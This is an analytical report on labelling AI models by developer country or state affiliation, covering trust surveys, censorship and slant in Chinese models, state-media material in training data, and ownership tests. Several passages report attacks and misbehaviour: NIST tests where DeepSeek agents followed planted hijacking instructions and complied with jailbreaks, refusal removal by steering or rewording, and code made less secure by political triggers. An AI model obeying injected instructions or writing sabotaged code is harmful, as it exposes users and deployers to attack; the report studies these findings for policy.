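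People may care about an AI system's nationality mainly when they think it affects the system's knowledge. In four studies, *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found that consumers were more likely to adopt content from a domestic AI system when it concerned their own country, but had no preference when it concerned a foreign country. They believed a domestic system would handle domestic matters better, and the preference weakened when efforts had been made to adapt the foreign system to the local market.

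This evidence suggests that an American might prefer an American model for booking a hotel in Ohio but not mind a Chinese one for booking a hotel in Chengdu. A travel company that has retrained a Chinese model on its own booking data could reasonably say so in its notice, because customers seem to give credit for local adaptation. This preference concerns competence, though, and the Americans in Liu and colleagues' experiment rated the two models equally competent. That may be because the models were introduced as general tools, with no mention of a local subject.

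National rivalry can add to the effect. In an experiment described in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026), people judged an identical model differently depending on whether it was attributed to their own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. In a separate survey experiment, messages that presented technology as a national threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. Cheng's summary gives no effect sizes, so the effects could be large or as modest as the trust gap in the American experiment.

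The same person can also prefer AI systems from different countries for different questions. *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, reports an interview with a Chinese graduate student who said she used DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But she trusted ChatGPT more when she wanted to complain about her university, because the Chinese government would not find out.

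### What people tell pollsters and what they use

Polls find more distrust of Chinese AI than these experiments might suggest, but people's answers vary considerably with the question. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, for a report published in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most, and Japan's were the most trusted foreign models. Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives net scores (the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them) of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China, which came tenth.

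Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries, including Canada, Britain and France, put China ahead of the United States in AI, but trust did not follow perceived ability. Many people could therefore see the label "Chinese model" as both a sign of quality and a reason for caution.

Americans' views on which country leads in AI look especially unsettled. In the Public First poll, 51 percent thought the United States was ahead and 24 percent thought China was. A few weeks later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 12 percent chose the United States, 36 percent chose China, 18 percent thought the countries were equal and 33 percent were unsure. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from its representative panel. Differences in samples and wording could explain much of the gap between the polls, but firm opinions would not vary this much from one survey to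 the next.

Pew also found that 43 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans, counting people who lean towards each party, thought China was more advanced. The parties agree more on oversight, as both distrust China to regulate the use of AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. None of these questions covered whether people would trust an answer from a Chinese model, so they are only a rough guide to how each party would respond to a label.

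"American" would not be a neutral label abroad either. In the Public First poll, 19 percent of people outside the United States said they did not trust American models. RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), a survey of adults in Singapore, found low confidence in both the United States and China on AI and more trust in Singapore's own institutions. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found very high trust in ChatGPT and Gemini across Africa, Asia and South America, and distrust concentrated in rich English-speaking countries.

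People are more willing to use an AI system than their survey answers about its origin suggest. Most of those who told Public First that they distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. *User Intent to Use DeepSeek for Healthcare Purposes* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's chatbot overtook ChatGPT in January 2025 as the most downloaded free app in the United States. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* makes a similar point about adoption worldwide.

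Downloads are weak evidence of trust, because a curious person can install a free app and delete it the same day. Use doesn't prove that people don't care about origin, since a cheaper or better product can outweigh a real concern. But a company that expects to lose customers over a notice about Chinese models should give more weight to these figures than to a poll.

Many people also care where a model runs. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 users by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the survey, 71 percent of American respondents and 87 percent of EU respondents were willing to use Chinese models, but more than half would do so only if the models ran outside China's infrastructure. More than three-quarters of the people in the Public First poll also thought it important to keep their data in their own country.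 The travel company in the earlier example could satisfy these people with a sentence such as "This model was built in China and runs on servers in the United States."

### Labels that say "AI" without naming a country

Researchers have tested "AI-generated" labels more thoroughly than origin labels, and have usually found that the AI labels change opinions of the source more than they change the message's influence. In the policy-message study described earlier, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, the messages raised support among 1,601 Americans by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose 0.11 points more with an AI label than with no label (95 percent interval −1.73 to 1.96). This interval rules out a reduction in persuasion of more than about 18 percent, a much more precise result than Liu and colleagues'.

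The exception was older participants, who responded less well to a message when it was labeled as coming from AI than when it was labeled as coming from a human expert. The data are from July 2024, so opinions about AI may have changed since. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had strong views, so people may respond differently on more divisive subjects.

Other studies disagree about whether people respond less favorably to content labeled as AI. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. A third found that messages tailored to the reader's personality were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. This third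 study is the most relevant to an assistant's answers because chatbots can tailor every reply.

An AI system can also do the labelling. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate political headlines. One group saw labels of political slant from GroundNews, which classifies news coverage as left, centre or right. A second group saw the same labels reversed, a third saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, and a fourth saw no labels or assessments.

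The title overstates the result. GroundNews's labels raised the headlines' perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. ChatGPT's assessments affected willingness to share more. Their effect was also more even across the political spectrum, whereas conservatives gave less weight to GroundNews's labels.

All three kinds of signal raised average accuracy ratings, including the reversed labels, which were wrong. People may take any notice as a sign that somebody has checked the content. If so, a short note on a model's origin could make a doubtful answer look more official.

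ChatGPT's influence also creates a problem that state-media labels never had. Someone who doubts a labeled chatbot's answer may check it by asking the same chatbot, whereas a reader who doubts an RT video can ask a chatbot about it.

### How a chatbot's answer differs from a news post

A state-media label may discourage sharing partly because friends would see it on the repost. People ask AI assistants questions in private, so an origin label can't discourage them through embarrassment unless they share the answer.

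A chatbot can also answer the doubts that a label raises, which may weaken the label's effect as the conversation continues. A sceptical reader of a *Global Times* article can stop at its weakest argument, but in a chat the same reader can raise the objection and get a reply. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants made about three times as many explicit concessions in the later rounds as in the first.

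One assistant also covers thousands of subjects. The label "China state-affiliated media" always appears next to news, whereas a notice on an assistant would appear above recipes and spreadsheets as well as questions about Taiwan. The notice is irrelevant to most of these, and a user who has learned to ignore it there will probably ignore it when it matters.

Many people will never choose the AI model they use. A traveller who opens a hotel company's help page has chosen the company, and may trust its assistant because of the brand. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, found that 29 percent of people trusted ChatGPT and 18 percent trusted Gemini, while fewer than 10 percent trusted most other brands, mainly because they had not heard of them. A well-known brand could easily influence trust more than a notice naming an obscure developer.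 The experiments on AI nationality described here presented AI systems under their own names, so they do not show how people react when a familiar company discloses a foreign supplier.

Habit may matter most. Someone who asks an assistant five questions a day will see its label about 150 times in a month and have as many chances to judge its answers. If the answers are good, experience will probably replace whatever the label suggested at first. But a user who has seen "Chinese developer" every day may blame China for the first serious mistake, when the same mistake from an unlabelled assistant would have seemed an ordinary error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three rounds may be too few to show resistance that builds slowly.

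### The missing experiment

A better test would give people an assistant to use for several weeks, with the same model writing every answer. Researchers would randomly show a notice naming an American, Chinese or European developer, a notice naming an open-source community, or no notice. The questions would range from hotel bookings to health and domestic politics, and include subjects in which the Chinese government has an obvious interest, such as Taiwan and tariffs.

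Researchers would include deliberate errors in some answers and correct them at the end, so they could see whether a label made people better at rejecting false answers or just more doubtful of true and false ones alike. They should also record what people do, such as checking another source, returning the next day or switching assistants, and compare the first week with the last.

To detect a label that cut persuasion by a quarter, they would need far more people than Liu and colleagues had. A quarter of the shift in that experiment is about 2.6 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. A common rule for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups is:

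people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d² = 16 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 710

Testing five versions of the notice would therefore require about 3,550 people, before allowing for dropouts. Testing whether the effect differs between hotels and Taiwan would require several times as many.

A second group of participants should see the same notices inside a familiar company's product, because the American disclosure plan concerns companies such as Airbnb. Researchers could also estimate how much cheaper a Chinese assistant would have to be before people chose it over an identical American one. Under the registered plan for *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, participants choose between AI assistants, including one from a public-sector provider, or choose none, and their choices are used to estimate what they would pay for particular features. Researchers could add the developer's country as one of those features.

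## Does a developer's country predict what its model says?

A developer's country does predict what its model says about Chinese politics. Chinese models refuse, dodge or slant answers about the Chinese government much more often than most American models do. Country predicts less on other subjects, because companies in the same country make different choices and because American models have also been trained on Chinese state media. An origin label can help readers only if it reveals something true about the answers, so these findings limit how useful any such label can be.

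Almost all the research compares China with the United States, so it offers little help in predicting what a French or Canadian model would say.

### How a government can shape a model

In China, the law partly shapes what models say. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before its release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the registration in 2024. It also quotes a Carnegie Endowment account of audits in which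 the regulator's teams concentrated on how models handled politically sensitive questions.

A company can comply by adding a filter, a separate program that reads the question or the model's draft answer and blocks anything that breaks the rules. Alibaba's online service for Qwen, for example, sometimes returns a content inspection error instead of an answer. The filter runs on Alibaba's computers, so a travel company that downloads Qwen and runs it in the United States runs it without the filter.

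A company can also train the model itself to avoid certain subjects. That training changes the weights, so the travel company downloads its effects too. The American security firm CrowdStrike found evidence of this when it ran DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights, with no filter. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The model often planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then declined to write it.

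### Refusals about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

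Government rules are not the only possible cause of the refusals. Chinese models might refuse because they were trained on censored Chinese text, but then they should answer much more freely in English, and the language of the question mattered much less than the developer's country. They might also be weaker or more cautious models, but then they should have refused the 30 least sensitive questions nearly as often as the rest, and they didn't. The ChatGLM version came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which fits the idea that the rules matter, although a single model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish the cause. A label doesn't depend on the cause, because someone deciding how far to trust an answer only needs the pattern to be reliable.

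Most of those models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition, and made copies that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused the English-language requests.

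| Developers | Activity in China | Activity in a foreign democracy | Activity in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, gave a user a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

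The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people in support of a government more often (54 percent) than requests that only criticised one (42 percent). That fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a fair amount of complaint but remove posts that could lead people to organise.

In the table's middle column, Chinese models refused almost a quarter of requests about activity in cities such as Washington and Atlanta, while the American models refused none. A Chinese-developer label would therefore usefully warn an American campaigner that the model might refuse to help. But she would find that out anyway when it refused, and could then try another one.

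### Slanted answers

A slanted answer looks like any other answer, so a label could add more here. Pan and Xu counted answers that failed to convey the key facts. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8 percent of the time, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites.

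In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

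That December, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which tested a Moonshot AI model. The model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These rates aren't comparable with September's because NIST had enlarged its set of questions by then.

Other researchers found a similar gap between languages. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese.

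The table of refusals above seems to conflict with this, because the Chinese models refused so often in English. When Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. This is partly because the models deflected in 23 percent of their Chinese answers, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would overestimate how freely the models answer in Chinese. The tasks also differed, since a model may describe a protest in English but refuse to help organise one.

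NIST has an interest in the result. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the DeepSeek findings showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST also measured agreement with only one government's narratives, so its tests can't show whether American models lean towards Washington's. But its main finding matches that of academics outside the US government.

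### The House committee's report on DeepSeek

In a report published on 16 April 2025, the House select committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to American security. It accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, copying American models, and covertly censoring answers to comply with Chinese law. The committee was arguing for policies including tighter export controls and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. Its evidence on copying came partly from OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek.

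The committee cites a reported figure, which it did not test itself, that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses 85 percent of its answers on topics sensitive to the party. Using different questions, Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time. Together, those categories cover at most about 58 percent of answers. Their method would miss answers that were accurate but one-sided, so the true share of altered answers could be higher.

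The committee also failed to distinguish DeepSeek's chatbot from its R1 model. SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) points out that the chatbot runs on servers in China and probably collects users' data there, but that American cloud companies were already running R1 on their own servers. The data accusation therefore concerns the chatbot, while the censorship accusation also applies in part to the model, as CrowdStrike's test of the raw weights later showed.

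The committee lacked evidence about how far the state controls DeepSeek's model, but said people must assume its answers serve Beijing's strategic interests. That may be a sensible precaution for an intelligence agency. As a basis for a state-affiliation label, it would justify labelling every Chinese model regardless of how it behaved in tests. The committee was right that DeepSeek's answers on Chinese politics are unreliable, but its claim that American models are more balanced needs more qualification.

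### Chinese state media in American models

A government can influence a model without any power over the developer, by spreading text online that developers collect for training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a public training dataset with articles that the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or that appeared on an official app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. More than 3.1 million documents in the dataset's Chinese section shared long passages with those articles. That is only 1.64 percent of the section, but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the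 rest, so a developer could not remove them just by blocking official sources.

The researchers tested whether commercial models had learned from this material by giving them the first ten words of distinctive state media phrases. GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 on more Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on unscripted state media or ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect.

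GPT-3.5 showed the same tendency without any extra training. Research assistants read pairs of its answers, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, their choices were almost evenly split. This comparison shows the direction of the slant better than its size, because a difference of one adjective counts as much as a complete contradiction.

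The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, the models gave more favorable answers about governments with less press freedom when asked in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that governments will now have a reason to influence models deliberately.

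Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main tests on newer models, and the results held. He also ranked nine models by how favourably they described China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both Chinese and English. He checked some of its English answers by hand and found phrases from state media such as "whole-process people's democracy". The developer's country therefore still predicts how strong the slant is, and NIST's low English rates from 2025 may not hold for newer Chinese models. But an "American model" label would mislead a Chinese speaker who took it to mean the answers were free of Beijing's influence.

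Developers can reduce this influence. The Latvian company behind *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, which it believes no developer had done before. Developers can also add their own slant. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic.

### American models also refuse

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models would criticise governments around the world. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, its researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five actively punish some political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The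 researchers made their requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about the permissive places and 34 percent of requests about the restrictive ones. The board gives separate rates for eight of them:

| Model | Developer's country | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
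| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

The two DeepSeek models refused about 33 percent of requests about restrictive places. The eight American models refused about 34 percent, as inferred from the overall average, so the developer's country did not predict a model's refusal rate on this test. The refusal rates of Google's two models differed by 30 percentage points.

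China was one of the five restrictive places, so the test could have missed a special sensitivity to Chinese politics. The researchers also ran the DeepSeek models on an American cloud service with the service's filters off, which removed one source of refusals. Even so, a user who wants a flyer criticising the king of Thailand would learn nothing from an origin label. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused, although the Oversight Board warns that a model's explanations don't reliably show why it refused.

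Caution about violence can look like censorship too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested several systems on Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek often refused articles on subjects that are sensitive in China, in both English and Chinese. OpenAI's moderation tool, which screens text for harmful content, also flagged that category more often than any other, usually for violence. Articles about political persecution describe violence, so a tool that wasn't designed to protect the Chinese government may still flag them.

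### Differences between companies, and retraining

Pan and Xu's four Chinese models had refusal rates ranging from 10 to 60 percent, so Chinese models can differ widely from one another. The average gap between the two countries can also depend on which models researchers include. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared refusals of harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with refusals of other harmful requests. The difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a gap at least that large, and the gap disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

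The results in *InfoOps Bench* (2026) point the same way. Ten of the 19 models tested were almost as willing to write about claims critical of China as about harmless political subjects, with a drop of less than 10 points. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to write about the claims critical of China (83 percent) than about the harmless subjects (70 percent). The benchmark mainly measures whether models refuse to help with propaganda campaigns, and some Chinese models look safer on it than they are because they refuse to discuss Chinese politics at all.

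A deployer can also change a model's behaviour. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee warned in November 2026 that renamed copies carry the original model's behaviour. They are probably right about ordinary retraining, since teaching Qwen about baggage allowances is unlikely to change how it responds to mentions of Tiananmen. But a company can deliberately remove a model's refusals. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers adjusted the internal signals of a Qwen model as it ran, and it then answered political questions that it had previously refused. Asked what young Chinese people think of their political system, the adjusted model gave a balanced answer instead of an anti-Chinese one.

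Ordinary users can sometimes get around refusals without modifying the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a program to reword the requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and the models then helped in 74.5 percent of cases.

Removing a model's refusals may not remove its slant. A model trained mostly on censored text may lack the information the censors removed, and a model that answers every question can still repeat state media.

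### Security

A model can answer honestly about Tiananmen and still write insecure code, so security needs separate evidence. CrowdStrike researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied a short, irrelevant description of the client. Without a description, 19 percent of the model's answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 16 percent for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to less secure code.

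CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek meant to do this. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's values may have taught it to associate these names with something bad, and that the association then made its work worse in general. Researchers call this kind of side effect *emergent misalignment*.

The size of the effect is uncertain. CrowdStrike sent each combination of task and client five times, so the Tibet figure is based on 250 answers. Of these, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. The researchers tried 121 descriptions, and a few would have produced unusually high rates by chance.

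An attempt to replicate the finding failed. gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of two sensitive descriptions and a neutral one. Each went with 20 tasks, five times over, and the results showed no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz notes that the original article left out many details and that the team had no background in security. The test was also too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent, it would have needed:

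answers per description ≈ 7.84 × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) ÷ 0.082² ≈ 410

It had 100, which gave it less than a 30 percent chance of succeeding. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result, which still needs a large independent test.

CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A label based on the base model's country would identify that model as American, even though its behaviour seems to have come from DeepSeek's training.

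NIST found a larger and more ordinary weakness in security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These results would matter to the travel company, because attackers could gain from hijacking an assistant that can change bookings. But they come from one developer's models in 2025, so they are evidence about DeepSeek more than about China.

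### Subjects where the country matters

A developer's country best predicts what its model says when someone asks a Chinese model about Chinese politics, particularly in Chinese. People in the Chinese diaspora are therefore among those who would benefit most from a label. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) warns that censorship meant for people inside China can reach the diaspora through AI models. In NIST's tests, the slant was weaker in English, but people reading in English are also less likely to recognise it.

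The Oversight Board's results suggest that, on the politics of other authoritarian countries, the choice of model matters much more than its origin. On American or European politics, Chinese models are less likely to help people organise, but none of these studies measured whether their answers on taxes or immigration lean a particular way.

A buyer choosing a model for programming would do better to look at security tests of that exact model than at its developer's country. The main exception is an organisation whose name or location is sensitive in China, such as a Uyghur rights group. If CrowdStrike is right, such an organisation has a reason to avoid DeepSeek-R1 that others don't.

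A developer's country probably predicts little about how its model handles everyday tasks such as booking hotels, though none of the tests covered these. Politics can still come up in a travel assistant, such as when a customer asks whether Taiwan requires a Chinese visa. If one message in 1,000 touches on Chinese politics and the model handles half of those badly, a label on every message would be relevant to one in 2,000. In a news app where one question in 20 concerns China, the same model would answer one question in 40 badly.

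## How would anyone decide that a model is foreign or state-controlled?

A company's headquarters, owners, base model and servers can each be tied to a different country. Anyone who applies an origin label has to choose which of these counts, then find out the facts. From 2018 to 2023, news platforms tried to settle which ones should count but did not. With AI, the facts are also hard to find, because a product can contain a renamed copy of someone else's model.

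### Funding, control and independence

YouTube based its notices on whether an outlet received government money. By August 2020 the notices covered outlets in 22 countries, mostly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Radsch (2020), who was then advocacy director of the Committee to Protect Journalists. Funding is the easiest criterion to check because public budgets usually list it. But YouTube's wording, "in whole or in part", applies equally to an outlet that gets 1 percent of its income from a government and one that gets all of it.

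Facebook labelled outlets that it judged to be under state editorial control. Its staff examined an outlet's ownership, government appointees in its management, its newsroom leadership, its income, and its procedures for complaints and corrections. An outlet could avoid the label by showing that a law protected its editorial independence, that it had working procedures to protect that independence, and that a credible outside body had assessed it. Twitter also tested for control, and it labelled government spokespeople and outlets' senior staff as well as the outlets themselves.

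Governments rarely publish their instructions to editors, so a platform that tests for state control has to infer it from appointments, laws and past coverage. Radsch called labelling "more art than science". CPJ and the news organisation ProPublica each found YouTube's labels inconsistent, and people at labelled outlets told CPJ they could not see how the platforms reached their decisions. Several journalists and experts said judging a government's interference in one outlet takes considerable expertise. Many wanted finer categories, applied to more organisations.

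Facebook announced its labelling policy in 2019 but delayed it, partly because media organisations lobbied against it. AI developers have more money than most broadcasters and would have at least as much reason to object.

### Twitter's label on NPR

On 4 April 2023, Twitter labeled the main account of NPR, the American public radio network, "US state-affiliated media", the same form of label it used for Russian and Chinese state outlets. Twitter's published policy still gave NPR as an example of an outlet exempt from the label because it had editorial independence. The company then deleted NPR from the policy.

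NPR said that less than 1 percent of its annual budget came directly from the federal government. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, told an NPR reporter that the label might not be accurate. Within days Twitter changed it to "government-funded media", a label based on funding rather than control, without any new finding about the network. NPR stopped posting on Twitter on 12 April.

Twitter gave the BBC the "government-funded" tag too. The BBC objected that British households pay for it through a licence fee, and Twitter changed the wording to "publicly funded". When Canada's CBC protested that the government supplied less than 70 percent of its money, Twitter eventually labelled it "69% government-funded media". Musk was probably joking, but a percentage is easier to check than the other labels. A few days later, Twitter removed all the funding labels.

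The dispute was partly about fairness to NPR and partly about the wording of Twitter's label. "State-affiliated" has no obvious threshold, so Twitter could stretch it to cover a network with a small federal grant, and NPR could not cite a funding figure to disprove it.

In *The State of State Media* (2021), Marius Dragomir and Astrid Söderström judged separately whether the state owned or governed each outlet, whether it supplied most of the outlet's money, and whether it controlled what the outlet published. They used the answers to sort outlets into seven types, from fully state-controlled media to independent public media. An outlet can depend on public money and still count as independent. Roughly four in five of the 546 state-administered outlets they studied lacked editorial independence, so a labeller who assumed that state money or ownership always meant editorial control would have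 been wrong about roughly one in five.

### State ownership and money in AI

The same separation works for AI developers with small changes. Ownership means shares and board seats. Funding includes grants, cheap computing and government contracts. Editorial control becomes a government's power over what the developer trains its model to say or refuse.

An ownership test could treat two Chinese developers differently even though China's content rules apply to the public services of both. In a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Zhipu, for example, took money in March 2025 from investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou.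 Moonshot AI's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture capital firm HongShan, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The test would therefore mark Zhipu as partly state-owned but might pass Moonshot.

Shareholdings can also understate influence. Since 2021, a fund linked to China's internet regulator has taken stakes of about 1 percent, below any ordinary ownership threshold, in subsidiaries of some large technology companies. Its stake in a ByteDance subsidiary came with a board seat.

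Companies can also arrange their ownership to fall just below any threshold. The American law that forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business treats a stake of 20 percent or more as foreign adversary control. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the joint venture that took over the business in January 2026. The venture may well be independent of ByteDance in practice, but a 19.9 percent stake is no better evidence of that than a 20.1 percent stake would be.

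### Whether Chinese law makes every Chinese company state-controlled

The House committees use a broader test based on jurisdiction. In their April 2026 letter to Airbnb (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen argue that China's system strips firms like Alibaba of "any practical ability to resist state demands". They cite the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law, which requires technical assistance to public security authorities. They also cite a 2020 Communist Party document directing entrepreneurs to align with the party's priorities.

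This test has two advantages. It requires no inside knowledge of a company, and it covers what the government could demand in the future as well as what it has done so far. A Chinese company that wanted to refuse an intelligence request under these laws would have little chance of winning in court.

A state-affiliation label based on jurisdiction alone would apply to every company in China, so it would give readers the same information as a developer-origin label in more alarming words. Other governments can compel companies too. American law lets the government order technology companies to hand over foreigners' messages, though with some court supervision and more room for companies to object than in China. That difference in legal protection is large, but a rule based on jurisdiction alone would have to spell it out.

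The jurisdiction argument is also much stronger for a remote service than for a downloaded copy. If Airbnb sent guests' messages to Alibaba's servers, Chinese authorities could demand them from Alibaba, but Alibaba has no messages to hand over when Airbnb runs Qwen in the United States.

Military use of an open-weight model is weaker evidence of state affiliation than it looks, because anyone can download the weights without the developer's help. According to IANS, the committees found that a July 2026 tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted Meta's Llama for military intelligence work, but nobody concluded that the Chinese government controlled Meta.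 A contract in which DeepSeek's own staff did the work would be much better evidence of affiliation than the tender.

### Governments and AI companies elsewhere

If the test is state ownership, one of the clearest cases is Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the open-weight Falcon models and belongs to a government research council. Switzerland's public universities released a publicly funded model, Apertus, in September 2025. Both models would qualify as state-funded, but a customer might reasonably worry about neither, or only about Falcon's answers on Gulf politics.

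Smaller government stakes are common. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in the French AI developer Mistral. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has also invested in Anthropic. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. A label reading "partly owned by a foreign government" would therefore be true of some leading American developers, but customers would learn almost nothing from it about how the models behave.

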